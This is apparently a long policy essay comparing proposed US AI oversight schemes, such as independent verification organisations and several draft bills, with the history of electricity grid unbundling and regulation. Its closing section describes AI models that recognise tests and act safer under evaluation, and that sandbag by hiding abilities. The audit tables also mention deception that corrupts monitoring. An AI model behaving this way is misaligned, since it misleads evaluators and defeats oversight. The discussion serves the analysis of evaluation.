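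Anthropic's June framework argued that government should be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. The bill that the company circulated in Congress in October would allow this only in narrow cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the threshold as a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its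 leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Hashim's comparison depends on what the government does today without such a law. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) adds that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Developers therefore no longer make the final decision on every release, but neither they nor the public can tell in advance what will satisfy the government.

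Three bills would be more definite, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed IVO, which could see its unredacted records at any time. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable only on a new finding.

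Trahan has since revised the bill. She published a new summary on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version, unlike the July one, would not override stronger state laws, and that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. The revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July details may therefore change again.

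Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before developers sold them or used them internally. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would do so only after 18 months.

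| Proposal | Who tests | Who sets the standard | Who can block a release | Who pays the tester | Who licenses the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Private certifier, if the developer opts in | Certifiers, under government oversight | Nobody; an uncertified developer lacks legal protection | Developer, by implication | Government |
| Fathom's IVO model | IVO | Government | Left open, but somebody must | Developer, presumably | Government |
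| Great American AI Act | IVO | CAISI | A court, at an attorney general's request | Developer, presumably | CAISI |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators | CAISI | Government, in narrow cases under the October bill | Developers may; the June framework also suggests pooled funds | Commerce Department registers them |
| OpenAI | Auditor that the developer retains | CAISI, for audit methods only | Nobody; government advises | Developer | Nobody |
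| ARI | Government, later with IVOs | Federal regulator | Government, with court review | Government at first | Government |
| FRONTIER Act | IVO | No binding federal safety standard | Secretary of Commerce | Developer, presumably | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | IVO | New Commerce regulator, presumably | Government, by withholding approval | Unclear | New regulator, presumably |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Government | Secretary of Commerce | Government, presumably | No licence needed |

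In many of these schemes, developers would choose or pay their own tester, a familiar weakness of company audits. The October bill would address this by barring payment that depends on the result. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require IVOs to show independence from the AI industry and disclose where their money comes from.

### Inspectors and operators

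The grid cannot run without the decisions an independent system operator makes throughout the day. Most of the AI bodies would only examine and report on a developer's decisions, so the developer could carry on even if the outside body did nothing.

| Body | When it acts | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent system operator | Every few minutes | Plants get no new instructions, and supply and demand drift apart |
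| Ball's certifier | When it certifies a developer, and in later checks | The developer can sell without legal protection |
| IVO under the Great American AI Act | Ongoing oversight, with audits twice a year | The release goes ahead |
| Evaluators in Anthropic's October bill | Periodically | The release goes ahead |
| Auditor in OpenAI's blueprint | At each audit | The release goes ahead |
| ARI's examiners | At scheduled points, with a standing supervision team | The release goes ahead, unless a safeguard is in dispute |
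| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Ongoing assessment, besides a separate annual audit | The release goes ahead |
| IVO and regulator under the MONITOR Act | Before release | The release waits |
| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act | Before release or internal use | The release probably goes ahead unless the Secretary blocks it |

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) is the source for the twice-yearly audits. Even where a bill calls an IVO's work "ongoing", the IVO would monitor and report continuously but not operate anything. Only the MONITOR Act clearly requires the developer to wait for approval.

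The case for IVOs gets less support from this comparison because independent operators, if they improved the grid, did so by making the decisions themselves, which an inspector does not do. PJM is therefore the wrong precedent for annual audits. An IVO is closer to FERC after 1996, when FERC investigated utilities' conduct after the fact. Unlike FERC, an IVO could demand records at any time and would not have to wait for a customer to complain.

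On the other hand, AI may not need an operator for every safety function. Balancing the grid was a job that already existed, but AI developers have no such shared job. One company's model can run without anyone adjusting another's, and an outside body that directed daily work at each company would add a layer of decisions, with more delays and mistakes. A release is also a single event. If a developer cannot release a model without explicit approval, an inspector who reviews it once beforehand has much the same power over that decision as an operator with continuous authority.

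That reasoning works less well after release. Ball notes that developers already make small updates to their models nearly every week, so an annual audit could miss about fifty versions. According to OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations, which Fathom summarises, a model's abilities also depend on the tools, memory and computing budget around it. A developer could pass an examination in March, connect the same model to better tools in April, and then sell a system the examiner never tested. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", but regulators would first have to define that term, and many small changes might never reach the threshold.

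Companies may use their most capable models internally for months before selling them, including for AI research. ARI would require developers to report quarterly on how far they had automated that research, and to report material changes within four business days. This is much faster than an annual audit, but companies would still report their decisions only after making them.

A closer AI equivalent of an operator would monitor a model's use alongside the developer's staff and could order them to restrict it, much as PJM directs a utility's staff to throw switches. The SAFE AI Act comes nearest to this in one respect, because it would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop new models. Such limits resemble a grid operator's instructions to a plant owner about how much to produce. ARI's standing supervision teams,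 modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would be continuously present but would not issue continuous orders.

Speed is another reason to want an operator for emergencies. Under the July FRONTIER text, an IVO could take up to 72 hours to refer an imminent risk. The Secretary would then have to make a finding and, where time allowed, give the company a chance to fix the problem. A grid operator facing an overloaded line can order a plant down within minutes, and any dispute about the order is handled afterward. ARI's version is closer to this, because a government order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless officials had asked a court to extend it.

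An operator must also take responsibility for its orders, as FERC required of RTOs. If an AI operator approved each change and set each limit, a developer whose model caused harm could say it had followed the operator's instructions. Ball thinks only the developer can take primary responsibility for some safety tasks, such as making models robust against attack and watching for illicit requests. An operator that directed this work would make it less clear who was responsible, without being able to do the work itself.

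The July FRONTIER text offers a partial remedy for inspectors. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule would penalise the IVO for missing a danger and leave the developer no excuse for ignoring a warning. An operator would need a similar rule for every order it gave and every order it decided not to give.

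## The case for full separation of ownership

People who favour full separation think a company will eventually find a way to influence any decision it profits from. Rules to prevent this have to cover every form the influence might take, because the company can use any that they miss. Supporters therefore think it is simpler to remove the profit, which on a grid means separate owners for the power plants and the lines. Appointing an independent operator does not separate ownership, and neither do many of the AI proposals.

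Between 1996 and 2009, the European Union moved from requiring separate accounts to requiring separate companies, and then gave member states a choice of arrangements that included separate owners.

### Separate accounts, then separate companies

The EU acted through directives, which member states must write into national law. The first electricity directive, in 1996, required integrated companies to let rivals use their lines and to keep separate accounts for those lines. Separate accounts let outsiders check whether a company was overcharging for its lines to subsidise its sales of power. But the directive let member states leave the terms of access to negotiation between the company and each rival, and it did not require them to have an energy regulator.

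The 2003 directive ended negotiated access. It required published tariffs and a national regulator independent of the industry. Integrated companies also had to run their lines through a legally separate company with its own organisation and decision-making. The parent could still own that company, approve its annual financial plan and limit its total debt. About half the member states went further and introduced some form of separate ownership for transmission.

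### The Commission's inquiry

Wholesale electricity prices rose in most European markets after 2003, and industrial customers complained that they could not get competing offers. In June 2005 the European Commission opened an inquiry under its competition powers. The electricity volume of its *Energy Sector Inquiry* (2007) describes how little legal separation had changed in some companies. Grid and sales staff often worked in the same building, ate in the same canteen and attended the same training. Some companies systematically copied e-mails to the other branch. In some groups the head of the grid company regularly joined the parent company's strategy discussions. Managers also moved between branches, so a grid manager who helped a new competitor might be harming a future employer.

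Companies that wanted to build power plants reported delays and high charges more often than refusals. The first assessment of an application could take 18 months. In Ireland, some connections built by the grid operator cost 17 to 51 percent more than earlier offers or outside firms' bids. One company in the Benelux countries abandoned a plant because the operator asked for so much money to reinforce the grid. The operator allegedly did not explain what caused the congestion. Companies in Belgium, Ireland and Germany said they could not check whether the congestion operators reported was real.

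The clearest examples concerned investment. Outside companies repeatedly asked for more capacity on certain cross-border lines, and the operators said it was impossible. When an operator's own sales branch wanted the capacity, the operator completed the expansion in a few months. The inquiry's final report, the European Commission's *Inquiry pursuant to Article 17 of Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2007), also notes that a national competition authority found one integrated company had stopped a project to keep capacity from its competitors.

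Much of this evidence came from rivals of the accused companies, and the Commission reported some of it only as allegation. Few companies had applied to connect new plants between 2000 and 2005, and outright refusals seemed rare. The integrated companies replied that the 2003 rules had only just taken effect in national law and deserved more time. The Commission answered that evidence gathered since its preliminary report supported the same conclusion, that every accused operator belonged to an integrated group, and that several of them already complied with the 2003 rules. Their compliance is the stronger point, because it suggests that the rules were too weak and not merely too new. Their membership of integrated groups proves less, since an independent grid company has no sister company to favour.

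Belgium allowed a more direct comparison because some of its local network companies belonged to integrated groups and others did not. Several companies with experience of both kinds said that, in their opinion, the independent ones did much more to help competition.

The Commission concluded that ownership unbundling would work best. It thought an independent system operator would help, but would need more detailed and costly regulation and would do less to encourage investment in the lines. It also said its consultation had found no significant savings from keeping plants and lines under one owner, but *Vertical disintegration in the European electricity sector* (Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt, 2017) later estimated that such savings were substantial.

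### The compromise of 2009

The consultancy Oxera expected political opposition to forced sales and suggested in *Energy sector inquiry* (2007) that the EU might have to settle for independent system operators instead. In the end, governments obtained an option that let the power company keep even more, the independent transmission operator (ITO). The French and German governments lobbied hard for it, according to Stern's *Past and Potential Roles of Electricity System Operators* (2015). The ITO was meant to prevent discrimination while keeping the advantages of a large integrated group, including its ability to finance investment.

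The 2009 directive let member states choose among three options.

| Option | Who owns the lines | Who runs them | What the power company may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership unbundling | Grid company | The same grid company | A minority stake with no votes, board appointments or control |
| Independent system operator | Power company | A separate operator | The lines |
| Independent transmission operator | Subsidiary of the power company | The same subsidiary | The subsidiary, under strict rules on its autonomy |

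Ownership unbundling under European law separates control but allows some shared financial interest. A power company can keep 30 percent of a grid company and collect dividends, as long as it has no say in how the grid company is run. The state can own both the plants and the grid if two separate public bodies control them. People who believe that every shared interest eventually corrupts would consider even this option too lenient.

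Many of the ITO rules address complaints from the inquiry. The grid company must own its lines and employ its own staff, and it may not borrow staff from its parent. The two companies may not share offices, computer systems or an auditor.

Other rules restrict movement between the grid company and the rest of the group. Most of the grid company's senior managers must have had no job, financial interest or business relationship with the rest of the group for three years before their appointment. The others must have done no management or other relevant work there for six months before theirs. People who work for the grid company may not hold shares in the rest of the group, and their pay may not depend on its results. A manager who leaves may not take a job elsewhere in the group for four years. The regulator can object to an appointment, or to an early dismissal that looks unjustified. Caputo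 wants similar protection for AI safety staff.

The European Commission's *The Unbundling Regime* (2010) presents the three options as equals and says each should remove the conflict of interest. Three years earlier, before the independent transmission operator (ITO) became an option, the Commission had rated separate ownership above an independent system operator. The law still favours separate ownership in some ways. Member states may use the two milder options only for lines that belonged to an integrated company on 3 September 2009, and no government may stop such a company from choosing full separation. *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019) kept that cut-off date for independent system operators. A power company from a country with a milder option also may not take control of a grid company in a country that requires separate owners.

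Ownership unbundling became the most common form in Europe. *Implementation of TSO Unbundling Provisions* (Horstmann, 2019) lists the Greek grid company ADMIE and the French company TIGF among those that switched to it from the ITO model, and Stern thought Germany was heading the same way. These moves do not prove that the ITO rules failed, since ADMIE, for example, switched because its shareholders had changed.

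### Germany before the Court of Justice

Germany allowed ITOs but wrote some of the rules for them more narrowly than the directive did. The Commission began asking questions in May 2014 and took Germany to the EU's Court of Justice in November 2018. Pitruzzella (2021), the advocate general who advised the judges before their ruling in *Commission v Germany*, proposed that the Court uphold all four of the Commission's complaints.

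One complaint was that German law counted only activities inside the EU when determining which companies belong to an integrated group. The Commission argued that a company that produces gas or electricity outside the EU and carries it through its own network inside the EU could delay investment in the parts of the network that its competitors use. Germany replied that activities outside the EU had no effect inside it, and that covering them would extend EU law beyond the EU's borders. Pitruzzella answered that the directive regulated only the conditions for running a network within the EU.

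German law also applied the waiting periods for managers only to people from the group's energy businesses. Germany saw no conflict of interest in hiring from the rest of the group, and it argued that wider restrictions would limit people's freedom to change jobs. The Commission thought the energy business's interests could influence the whole group. If only energy jobs counted, a group could presumably move a manager from its power plants to its property division and then to its grid company.

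The complaint about shares involved ordinary employees. Germany required the grid company's managers to sell any shares in the rest of the group by the end of March 2016, but let other employees keep those they had acquired by March 2012. Many employees had built up savings through these shares, and Germany said they had little influence over daily operations. Pitruzzella noted that the directive did not distinguish between managers and other staff. He thought that employees might still influence decisions and that they could sell their shares at the market price.

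The last complaint was about the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The German government had issued regulations on how to calculate network charges, detailed enough to specify price indices and interest-rate benchmarks. Germany argued that elected politicians should make the basic choices and the regulator should apply them.

In *CJEU Case C-718/18 / Judgment* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld all four complaints on 2 September 2021. The law firm White & Case explains in *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator* that the Court wanted the regulator to be independent of parliament as well as the government, and calls this almost irreconcilable with the German understanding of the rule of law. The Bundesnetzagentur (2021) said it would have to change how it worked, but it kept applying the existing German rules until parliament replaced them.

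The Court ruled on how Germany had written its law and did not find that any German grid company had favoured its parent. Pitruzzella relied on a hypothetical example and on conflicts he thought nobody could rule out. The case nevertheless supports the argument that rules are a poor substitute for separate owners. More than nine years after the ITO rules took effect, a court was still deciding whose shares and which previous jobs they covered. Neither dispute would have arisen if the grid company had no parent, although the dispute about the regulator could have. A defender of the ITO could fairly reply that the Court closed the gaps.

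### Why Britain separated its operator again

National Grid already met the European standard for ownership unbundling. But it ran the system for all of Great Britain while earning a regulated return on its own lines in England and Wales. Stern notes that the British energy regulator, Ofgem, had once considered and rejected separating the operator from the owner of the lines.

The conflict of interest was between running the system and building more of it. Suppose either a £500 million line or a contract with a battery owner would relieve the same bottleneck. With a permitted return of 5 percent, the line would earn its owner up to £25 million a year, while the battery contract would earn it nothing. An operator owned by the company that owns the lines has a reason to recommend the line even if the battery contract would cost customers less.

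Britain first tried separating its electricity system operator within National Grid. Anaya and Pollitt, in *Regulating the Electricity System Operator*, studied operators in other countries while the British one was becoming more independent. They argued that regulators should worry less about an operator's own budget than about how efficiently it buys services that keep the grid stable. Batteries and power plants sell these services, which can be an alternative to building lines. The British operator became a legally separate company within the National Grid group in April 2019. In January 2021 Ofgem recommended removing it from the group. Ofgem based this recommendation on National Grid's incentives rather than on a proven case of favouritism.

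The government used powers in the Energy Act 2023 to buy the operator for £630 million on 1 October 2024 and renamed it the National Energy System Operator (NESO). NESO runs the electricity system and plans for both electricity and gas. It is a government-owned company with its own licence from Ofgem, and it is supposed to make its operating decisions independently of ministers.

An early test of NESO's independence came in March 2025, when a fire at a substation in west London closed Heathrow airport for most of a day and the government asked NESO to investigate. NESO reported in July that National Grid's transmission company had detected high moisture in part of the transformer in 2018 and had failed to deal with it. Ofgem then opened its own investigation into the company. If the fire had happened a year earlier, when National Grid still owned the system operator, one National Grid subsidiary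 would have been investigating another.

This is good evidence that NESO will publish findings that embarrass the owner of the lines, but it is little help in judging whether NESO plans the grid more neutrally, which was the main reason for creating it. New lines take many years to plan and build, and nobody can observe what National Grid's operator would have recommended instead.

### AI evaluators who owe developers nothing

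Full separation in AI would mean that the people who judge a model do not depend on any developer for their jobs, tools, computing power or funding. It would not require developers to sell their models. A licensed private verifier that owns no models might still depend on developers, for example if they paid its fees and later hired its staff.

Concern about funding became more urgent in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerages fund FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. Under the proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares industry funding to the system in which bond issuers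 paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that public governors can acquire conflicts of interest too.

They would separate three kinds of work. AI companies would not fund the work of defining what counts as safe or tested, but would pay for shared testing tools, which an engineering body such as MLCommons could maintain. Institutions with a record of working in the public interest would evaluate the models. Their example pairs RAND, a research institute that can handle classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil and political rights. ARI's blueprint and the SAFE AI Act would rely on government examiners instead, at least at first.

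The plan stops short of full separation, since developers would fund the tools and could lend engineers to build them. Nguyen and colleagues also want developers to commit to several years of funding and to give access to their models, so that no company could quietly withdraw either. This may be enough without full separation. Grid users pay for the grid's operator, but none of them can cut its funding because they dislike a decision. An evaluator could probably take money from developers safely if the law set the amount and developers could not choose who received it.

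The usual objection is that developers have the expertise and the computing power. Nguyen and colleagues largely accept this. They expect people who can test advanced models properly to be the scarcest resource, and they say no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated such models at scale. An evaluator that borrows a developer's computing power can test only as much as the developer allows, and the developer may be able to see the tests.

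Britain faced a similar objection, because the people who knew how to run its grid worked for National Grid. The government solved this by buying the whole operation, including its staff and control rooms. It could similarly hire an AI developer's testing team, but the team would soon know little about the developer's newest model, whereas a control engineer's knowledge of the grid stays useful for years. Governments would also have to compete with AI companies' salaries. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, stable careers, and rules on conflicts of interest.

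Copying the ITO's three-year waiting period would probably be a mistake, because it would exclude many of the people who know current models best. Rules on shares and pay would exclude fewer of them. But these rules would be harder to apply than in Germany, where employees could sell their shares at a market price, because shares in a private AI company may be hard to sell. The German dispute over which companies belong to a group would also arise again, since an evaluator's staff might own shares in a cloud company that supplies a developer and has invested in it.

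Part of the Commission's case for separate owners also does not apply to AI. An independent grid company earns money when it builds lines and more people use them, so separation gives it a reason to do its job well. A publicly funded evaluator has no reason to favour a developer, but it earns nothing extra by being quick or thorough. Stern notes a similar weakness in operators that own few assets, because regulators can put little of the operators' revenue at risk.

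The case for full separation is therefore strongest for setting standards. That work needs expertise but little computing power, and it doesn't require a developer's permission. Evaluators can have separate staff and funding, but they still need the developer's permission to examine the model.

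## Whether an outside body can learn what it needs to know

An independent evaluator can still misjudge a model, because the developer knows things the evaluator needs to know and cannot easily observe. Economists call this an information asymmetry. On the grid, the owners of power lines knew how much more their lines could carry, and the owners of power plants knew what their plants cost to run and whether reported breakdowns were real. Independent operators acquired the knowledge about lines but not about plants.

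### How much more a line can carry

When Entergy turned Clarksdale away in 1999, it relied on a posted figure called available transfer capability. This is the amount of power that a set of lines can still carry for new customers. In simplified form:

available = total capability − reliability margin − capacity benefit margin − existing commitments

The reliability margin covers surprises, such as a bad forecast or a failed line. The capacity benefit margin is capacity kept free so that local suppliers can import power in an emergency, which lets them own fewer plants. Existing commitments are capacity that the company has already promised. The full calculation also adds back capacity that customers have released and allows for power flowing in the opposite direction.

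Suppose some lines can carry 1,000 megawatts. The company subtracts a reliability margin of 100, a capacity benefit margin of 50 and commitments of 600, which leaves 250. A rival that wants 200 megawatts can have them. If the company raises the reliability margin to 200, only 150 are left, which is too little for the rival. The company's own plant may then make the sale.

An outsider could check the commitments against contracts and the total against equipment ratings. The margin is harder to dispute because it depends on how wrong tomorrow's forecast might be, and a cautious engineer with no commercial interest might also choose 200. FERC's *Preventing Undue Discrimination and Preference in Transmission Service* (2006) reports that customers often complained of unreasonably high margins. Many companies had published only a summary of their method, so customers could not tell why a company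 granted one request and denied another.

In 1996 FERC expected utilities to post accurate capacity figures out of self-interest, because their own traders could buy only the capacity they posted. But a utility has no such incentive when it gains more by keeping a rival off the line than by using the line itself. According to FERC's *Statement* (2007) on its new rule, each utility could choose its own method of calculating capacity until 2007.

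The new rule, Order 890, required companies to calculate every component consistently and to disclose their data and assumptions. It did not impose a single formula, because FERC thought the main danger was inconsistent inputs. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the industry's reliability standards, drafted standards for three methods. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Calculation of Available Transfer Capability* (2009) approved them. Each company had to describe its method in enough detail for someone with the same data to check the result. It also had to list the risks covered by its reliability margin and exclude from that margin any risk already covered by its capacity benefit margin. Companies also had to share data with neighbouring operators, which had previously been voluntary.

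One of these requirements is that a company may not use more restrictive assumptions when it sells capacity than when it plans its own operations. If its control room plans for tomorrow with a margin of 100, it cannot use a margin of 200 when selling capacity to a rival. An auditor can check this by comparing two documents, even if nobody knows the right margin. AI regulators could borrow this rule. A developer that tells customers its model can work unsupervised for a day should not be able to tell a safety examiner that the model is too unreliable to be dangerous on its own.

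Companies kept some discretion because grids differ. The three methods give similar but not identical answers, so a discrepancy between neighbouring companies' figures does not prove that either company cheated. FERC worried that companies would write vague extra assumptions into their documents, and proposed that NERC audit the documents for anything that would stop others from reproducing the figures. FERC couldn't just demand higher figures, because some companies had overestimated their capacity and sold more than their lines could safely carry.

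The standards could take effect no earlier than late 2010, more than 14 years after FERC first told companies to post the figure. Agreeing on how to calculate it took that long even though engineers already understood the physics. FERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Proposal To Retire Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2023) withdrew them as reliability standards from February 2024 and left the subject to mandatory business practice standards. FERC accepted NERC's argument that the figure matters for trade, while operators keep the grid safe by monitoring actual flows. An AI overseer has no comparable live measurement of danger.

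Most regional operators now calculate the figure themselves, so they need an owner's data about its lines but not its choice of margin.

### What California's operator could not see

California had separated its industry further than FERC required, but the separation gave the grid operator no information about what was happening inside power plants. The operator, the California ISO, was independent and ran most of the grid. The three big utilities had sold many of their plants to other companies, five of which (Duke, Dynegy, Mirant, Reliant and AES/Williams) controlled nearly 17,000 of the roughly 45,000 megawatts in the ISO's area.

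A company with several plants can profit by withholding some of its power. Suppose it owns 1,000 megawatts of capacity that cost $30 per megawatt-hour to run, and the market price is $50. Its profit is $20,000 an hour. If it shuts down 200 megawatts and the shortage pushes the price to $80, its profit on the other 800 megawatts is $40,000 an hour. The company can falsely claim that a boiler has failed, which regulators call physical withholding, or offer the 200 megawatts at a price nobody will pay, which they call economic withholding. To catch the company, the operator would have to know the condition of the boiler or the true cost of the power.

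Between November 2000 and May 2001, Californians had blackouts or service interruptions on 38 days. The interruptions affected large customers who had accepted that risk in return for lower rates. The state's utility regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), compared what five companies' plants produced each hour with what they could have produced. According to the CPUC's *Report on Wholesale Electric Generation Investigation* (2002), the companies could have prevented all four days of blackouts in southern California and 65 percent of the blackout hours in the north by running all their available capacity. On the 32 days when blackouts or interruptions were statewide, each company had between 37 and 46 percent of its capacity out of service or unused.

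The CPUC's estimate is generous to the companies in accepting every reported breakdown as genuine, although there were far more than in earlier years. It is also harsh, because it counted unused power against them even when the operator had not accepted their offers or local lines were full. The CPUC was not a neutral party, since it had ordered the utilities to sell these plants. Withholding was also only part of the problem. FERC (2020) traces the start of the crisis to a drought, inadequate infrastructure and flawed market rules, which it says enabled the manipulation that prolonged the crisis.

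Better proof came from one company's own records. FERC's staff ordered Reliant to review its market data and recordings of its traders' telephone calls. Late in 2002, Reliant reported that some employees had offered less power than usual on two days in June 2000 (FERC, 2003). The transcripts show that they did it to raise prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reliant Energy to Refund $13.8 Million*. The refund equaled FERC's estimate of the most that Reliant could have gained. A company that only has to return its gains when caught still profits on average if it sometimes escapes detection. However, Reliant's other settlements over the crisis were larger, including one that FERC said could total $50 million.

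Regulators had four main remedies for what they could not see, and each left something out.

- Metering shows how much a plant produced, but not why it produced no more.
- Mandatory data can include every plant's reported outages and available capacity. In California these reports came from the companies themselves, so a 2002 state law let officials monitor outages as they happened, judge whether unplanned ones were legitimate, and penalise violations.
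- Bid caps limit the reward for withholding. In the example above, a cap of $54 would leave the company with $19,200 an hour if it shut down 200 megawatts, which is less than it earns by running everything.
- Audits check the company's reports against its own records. In one refund settlement Reliant accepted independent audits of its outages twice a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reliant Resolves Claims Linked to Energy Crisis*.

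Of these, only the cap works without anyone knowing whether the boiler really failed. But it has to be close to the ordinary price, and if it is too low, owners of expensive plants have a legitimate reason not to run them. Regulators disagreed about the right level. When FERC raised California's cap from $92 to $250 per megawatt-hour, the CPUC called the increase "enormous and unjustifiable".

### Four levels of access to an AI developer

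How much an AI evaluator can learn depends first on what the developer lets it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from more auditing, but the paper openly states what each level would miss.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Duration | What it could still miss |
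|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Outputs from several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use and past incidents, staff across departments | Months at least | Problems in whatever it did not sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
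| 3. High | The full internals of every model, training data, safety-related messages, major decisions as they happen | Several years | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| 4. Very high | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Continuous | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At the first level, the auditor gives the model questions and tasks and studies its answers. The auditor can also read the model's written reasoning and the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. If the model writes a working cyberattack, the auditor learns, without having to trust anyone, that the model can do this. But if the model fails, the auditor must rely on the developer's word that this was the right version and that no more capable one exists.

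The second level resembles Order 890. The auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests to check the reported results. It also compares release checklists and decision records with the official procedure, and uses statistical signatures to confirm that customers are using the model it examined. This can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that the parts it did not sample are similar to those it did. A developer often has many models at once, and an auditor might approve the public one without seeing an internal version with fewer restrictions and more access to the company's systems.

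The third level adds something like a power plant's meter, a way to account for all the computing a developer uses. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so an auditor with a full account can rule out a large secret training run. Because the account measures only the amount of computing, it would not show whether a permitted run was teaching the model something dangerous. The auditor therefore also needs the training data and the model itself.

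Only the fourth level is designed for a developer that is actively trying to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues thought it might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they judged the fourth level infeasible and the third at least very difficult. They expected the second to be ready by mid-2026 and thought that, with large investments, the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth late that year. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, start at $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit and rise to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

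### What evaluators get now

Most outside assessments have not reached even the first level, because they use only public products and public information. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who allow more access usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. Evaluators usually assess a model once, and companies then update it without inviting them back. The White House's demand that frontier developers hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 may make access less voluntary, but hiring an auditor does not determine what the auditor may see.

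Outside testers also have little time. The British government's testing body, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called rigorous testing on tight schedules a key challenge, especially before a release. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of work, describes three tiers of tests. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If they raise concerns, staff spend another one to two weeks trying harder to bring out the model's abilities. The deepest tests use outside experts, sometimes measure how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, and can take several weeks.

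These figures make the 30 days that Demis Hassabis proposed for testing before release look short. If the tiers run in sequence, the first two would take 14 to 28 days, leaving two to 16 days for the third, which may need several weeks and would be used for the models that had already caused concern. Evaluators could start all three tiers at once, but they would then use their scarcest staff on models that turn out not to need the third tier.

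UK AISI did not think its results could certify a model as safe. It said it was a long way from being able to claim that it had found the most a determined user could get out of a model. It also did not know how often the quick tests would miss something the slow ones caught. AI now automates more of this work, but speeding up a test does not ensure that it measures the right thing.

Evaluators also lack an agreed way to turn results into an estimate of risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling by developers without defining the term, and that experts disagree about what qualifies. Two honest evaluators with the same data could therefore reach very different conclusions.

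Grid regulators faced a similar problem on a smaller scale and acted without waiting for everyone to adopt one formula. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to record which model version they tested, with what tools and for how long, and what they assumed about attackers. Others could then reproduce the tests and see which assumptions caused a disagreement. This would make convenient assumptions harder to hide, though it would not show who was right.

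### When the model recognises the test

Even an auditor with full access to an honest developer can be misled if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Models sometimes do recognise tests, for example because the scenario is too tidy, the people in it have implausible names, or the task resembles a published benchmark.

A model that recognises tests can appear much safer than it is. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100 tasks that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tests should expect to see one harmful act instead of ten, because only about 100 of the tests will seem real to the model. If the next version recognises 99 percent, the evaluator should expect one harmful act in 10,000 tests, and the model will appear ten times safer than the previous version even though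 its behaviour in real use has not changed.

A model can also sandbag, which means hiding an ability during a test. UK AISI noted the concern that someone might manipulate a future system so that it fails particular tests. An evaluator that took such a failure as evidence of weak safeguards or weak abilities would be wrong, and more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

Full access does not solve this, because researchers can only partly interpret the billions of numbers that make up a model. An auditor with complete logs can prove which model a company trained, on what data, and where it ran, but not how it will act in untested situations. Brundage and colleagues say that even an auditor at the third level might miss unknown weaknesses in methods for controlling models' behaviour.

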